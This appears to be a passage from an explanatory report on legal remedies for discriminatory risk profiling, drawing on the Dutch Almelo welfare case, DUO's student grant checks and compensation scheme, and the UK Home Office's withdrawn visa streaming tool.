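The Centrale Raad van Beroep (2017), the highest Dutch court for welfare disputes, overturned that decision. It accepted that municipalities may use risk profiles to save money and fight fraud. But Almelo needed very weighty reasons to investigate only people of Turkish origin or nationality, and its reasons were mostly practical. It had a reliable partner in Turkey, and many of its welfare recipients were Turkish. The court held that the selection was discriminatory and that Almelo could not use what the law firm had found. Almelo could not use the couple's admission either, because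 the interview had followed directly from the unlawful investigation.

The couple won because of how Almelo had chosen whom to investigate. Almelo had to justify that choice, and its failure to explain how many people of each nationality had remained after each selection step counted against it. Nobody had to prove that an official depended too heavily on a profile. Any official who saw the land register might have stopped the payments.

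If municipalities could use evidence from discriminatory investigations, they would have little reason to stop them, and a welfare recipient with an undeclared house in Spain would remain much less likely to be caught than one with land in Turkey. Excluding the evidence has a drawback, since the couple may not have been entitled to welfare. The court partly addressed this by allowing Almelo to investigate them again by lawful means. It said the municipality could start from a later valuation of the plot, at €9,721, which the couple had submitted themselves. They could therefore still lose their benefit despite winning the case.

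*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Peters and Van Ark, 2018), a parliamentary question and the government's answer, deals with dozens of such rulings since 2015, some of which favoured the municipalities. The government concluded that a profile could use foreign origin in general but could not single out one nationality. The distinction is narrow, because a profile that covers every foreign origin still leaves out people of Dutch origin.

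### Ordinary mistakes and breaches of rights

Not every unlawful selection has this effect. In December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court considered a taxpayer's complaint about a project to check tax returns and a database of suspected fraud. He had raised it too late for a ruling on his own case, but the court set out general principles. According to a summary from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service, unlawful handling of someone's data does not normally affect the lawfulness of a tax check, but it may if the authority selected the person using a criterion that breached a fundamental right, such as the right not to be discriminated against. A case note, *Geen correctie van aangifte als controle voortvloeit uit risicoselectie* (2021), adds that the tax court can neither reduce the tax bill nor award damages for unlawful data processing alone.

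Under this approach, the typing error that caused Dina's label would probably count as an ordinary mistake. A label based on a list of suspect nationalities might breach her rights, but she would need some sign that the list had affected her. Similarly, according to legal advice on tax published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, courts should not demand much detail from a taxpayer who alleges discriminatory selection, because taxpayers can see little of the process. But the taxpayer must offer some concrete facts about their own case, and pointing out that the database exists is not enough.

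Excluding evidence would also help a visa applicant less. Almelo needed evidence to justify taking away a benefit, whereas Dina must prove that she qualifies for a visa. Even if the Home Office ignored everything its extra checks found, the irregular payments would still be in the bank statements she supplied. English civil courts also generally admit relevant evidence that was improperly obtained, although they can exclude it.

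### Home visits for students

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. The education ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024) describes how DUO looked for students who claimed the grant while living at home. Software gave each student points for age, type of education and distance from their parents' address, and sorted them into six risk categories. DUO's staff went through the list and chose whom to visit. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned neighbours and reported back to DUO, which could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

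None of the criteria mentioned ethnic origin. According to answers given to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, vocational students received more points than students at universities of applied sciences, who received more than other university students. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* recounts that journalists from four news organisations revealed in June 2023 that DUO had mainly checked students with a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile and switched to random checks.

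Later research found that the software labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff chose students from the first group for home visits six times as often. If the second figure includes the effect of the software's labels, the staff roughly tripled the disparity. The researchers found no sign that individual officials did this deliberately. Instructions, such as a rule against visiting student houses and care institutions, could partly explain it.

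Random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. In March 2024 the education minister concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, meaning that apparently neutral criteria had put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. The technology news site Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found the algorithm discriminatory and said DUO had never evaluated how it worked.

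Bamenga and Soepboer (2024) noted in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer*, that some students challenging DUO's decisions had needed years to win in the highest administrative court. People could not take complaints about this kind of government action to the Dutch human rights institute, because equal treatment law did not cover it.

On 29 October 2024, the district court of Overijssel held that DUO could not use evidence from its discriminatory selection process against a student. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. DUO's criteria had looked neutral, whereas Almelo had openly picked out people with ties to Turkey, but neither could use the evidence it had gathered.

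Two weeks later, the minister announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from this process between 2012 and June 2023. This affected about 10,000 students, although only about 80 had cases in progress and 23 had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. A decision normally becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. But DUO had to reconsider a closed case if a student presented new facts, and the minister thought the findings of discrimination would qualify.

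Unlike Almelo, DUO could not investigate again, because it had no way to establish where a student had been living years earlier. The minister put the cost of the reversals at just over €47 million, or about €4,700 per student, plus €14 million for administration. He acknowledged that students who had deliberately cheated would benefit too.

### Compensation for a visit

In the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a later education minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm to these students. DUO had broken data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and the home visits had violated students' privacy.

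About 10,000 students who had been penalised will be offered €2,000 plus interest, in addition to having their penalties reversed. They can ask for an individual assessment instead, but they lose the standard offer, have to prove their losses and may receive less. About 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty will be offered €500. Up to 4,000 others who had visits during trials between 2009 and 2012 have to come forward, because DUO does not know exactly who they are.

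The €500 offer is a clear example of compensation for the selection and visit alone. These students kept their grants, so there was no penalty for a court to cancel.

The ministry expects compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. It plans to finish the reversals in 2028 and the compensation in 2030. DUO is handling the claims itself, and some former students doubt it will be objective.

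In April 2026 Boomsma asked the government, in *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), to make automatic offers only to people whom DUO had wrongly identified as fraudsters. But DUO has no lawful evidence to distinguish them from those it identified correctly. The ministry has said that a student's past conduct might still affect the amount in an individual assessment.

### What each remedy achieves

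The table compares five remedies that a court or agency might use after an unlawful flag or decision.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one decision | A new decision, which may be another refusal | A legal error in that decision |
| Fresh decision by an official who cannot see the flag | Removes the flag's direct influence | A reason to decide again, and a file without traces of the flag |
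| Order against the system | Protects future applicants | Proof that the system or its use is unlawful |
| Reopening past cases | Helps people who never sued | A fault that affected the group, and records of who belonged to it |
| Compensation | Money for harm that a new decision can't undo | A legal wrong and usually proof of loss |

In the earlier example, officials refuse 51 of 100 flagged applicants, six of them because of the flag. If Dina sues alone and wins, the other 50 gain nothing, and the next official may see the same flag. In *Mehrara*, the Canadian court ordered a different officer to decide the case again but did not require the department to change its software.

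If the office instead decided all 51 cases again without the flag, and its officials were perfectly consistent, six people would get visas without having to prove that the flag had caused their refusal. Redeciding the cases would take one official about two days at Croydon's old benchmark of 25 red applications a day. Real officials disagree, so other results would change too. The office would also have to hide the earlier refusal from the new official, because it might influence them as much as the flag had influenced the first.

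A court can make an order against a flagging system based on the system's rules alone. If a visa office automatically flagged certain nationalities without legal authority, a court could stop the practice without measuring how officials responded to the flag. That would protect future applicants, but the 51 people's refusals would still stand.

An office can reopen past cases only if it knows whom it flagged. DUO has precise records of the students it checked from 2012 onward, but not of those in the earlier trials. In Canada, IRCC deletes Chinook's material daily, which could cause a similar problem.

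Compensation is especially difficult if a claimant has to prove that the flag caused a loss. On these figures, Dina would have only a 12% chance of being one of the six people refused because of the flag. A standard payment to all 51 avoids that problem but costs more. At £2,000 each, the office would spend £102,000, or £17,000 for each of those six. That would be poor value as compensation for lost visas, but easier to defend if the office had discriminated against all 51 when it selected them.

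### The refusals that Britain left alone

New applicants benefited immediately when the Home Office withdrew its visa streaming tool in August 2020. Trendall reported that the interim system would not sort some groups, including people eligible for an electronic visa waiver. The Home Office said it would make its processes "even more streamlined and secure", according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

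The Home Office does not appear to have reviewed its past refusals. The main orders JCWI sought did not include such a review, and its announcement, *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), does not mention reopening past cases. Neither does a later ministerial answer by Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*, although the question was only about what had replaced the tool. These sources do not rule out a review, but a general one covering five years of refusals would have been hard to miss.

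Croydon alone refused about 3,300 red-rated visit applications in the first two months of 2017. By August 2020 the applicants had missed the normal time limit for challenging those refusals.

Tapp (2025), in *Visas*, gave the government's answer that refused visitors can apply again and address the reasons they were given for the refusal. He said there were no plans to change this. A new application is a reasonable solution if the problem was a missing payslip. It is less useful if a red rating made an official distrust the payslip, because the applicant may not know the rating existed. The applicant also has to pay another fee, and the earlier refusal remains on record.

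Sometimes a new visa would come too late to help. JCWI mentioned four siblings from Nigeria who could not travel to their sister's wedding in Britain, though it did not show that the streaming tool had caused this.

DUO also stopped using its risk profile without immediately cancelling past penalties. The minister agreed to reverse them only after more than 16 months, several studies and a court ruling. In Britain, the Home Office continued to deny that its tool had discriminated, and no court ruled on the question. DUO's solution would not have suited visas anyway, because reversing every red-rated refusal would have meant admitting people who did not qualify.

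JCWI might have sought a smaller commitment in the settlement, under which the Home Office would keep its records of the ratings and decide a random sample of red-rated refusals again, with the colour visible in half the cases and hidden in the other half. If officials had granted many more visas when they could not see the colour, there would have been a strong case for reopening the other red-rated refusals.
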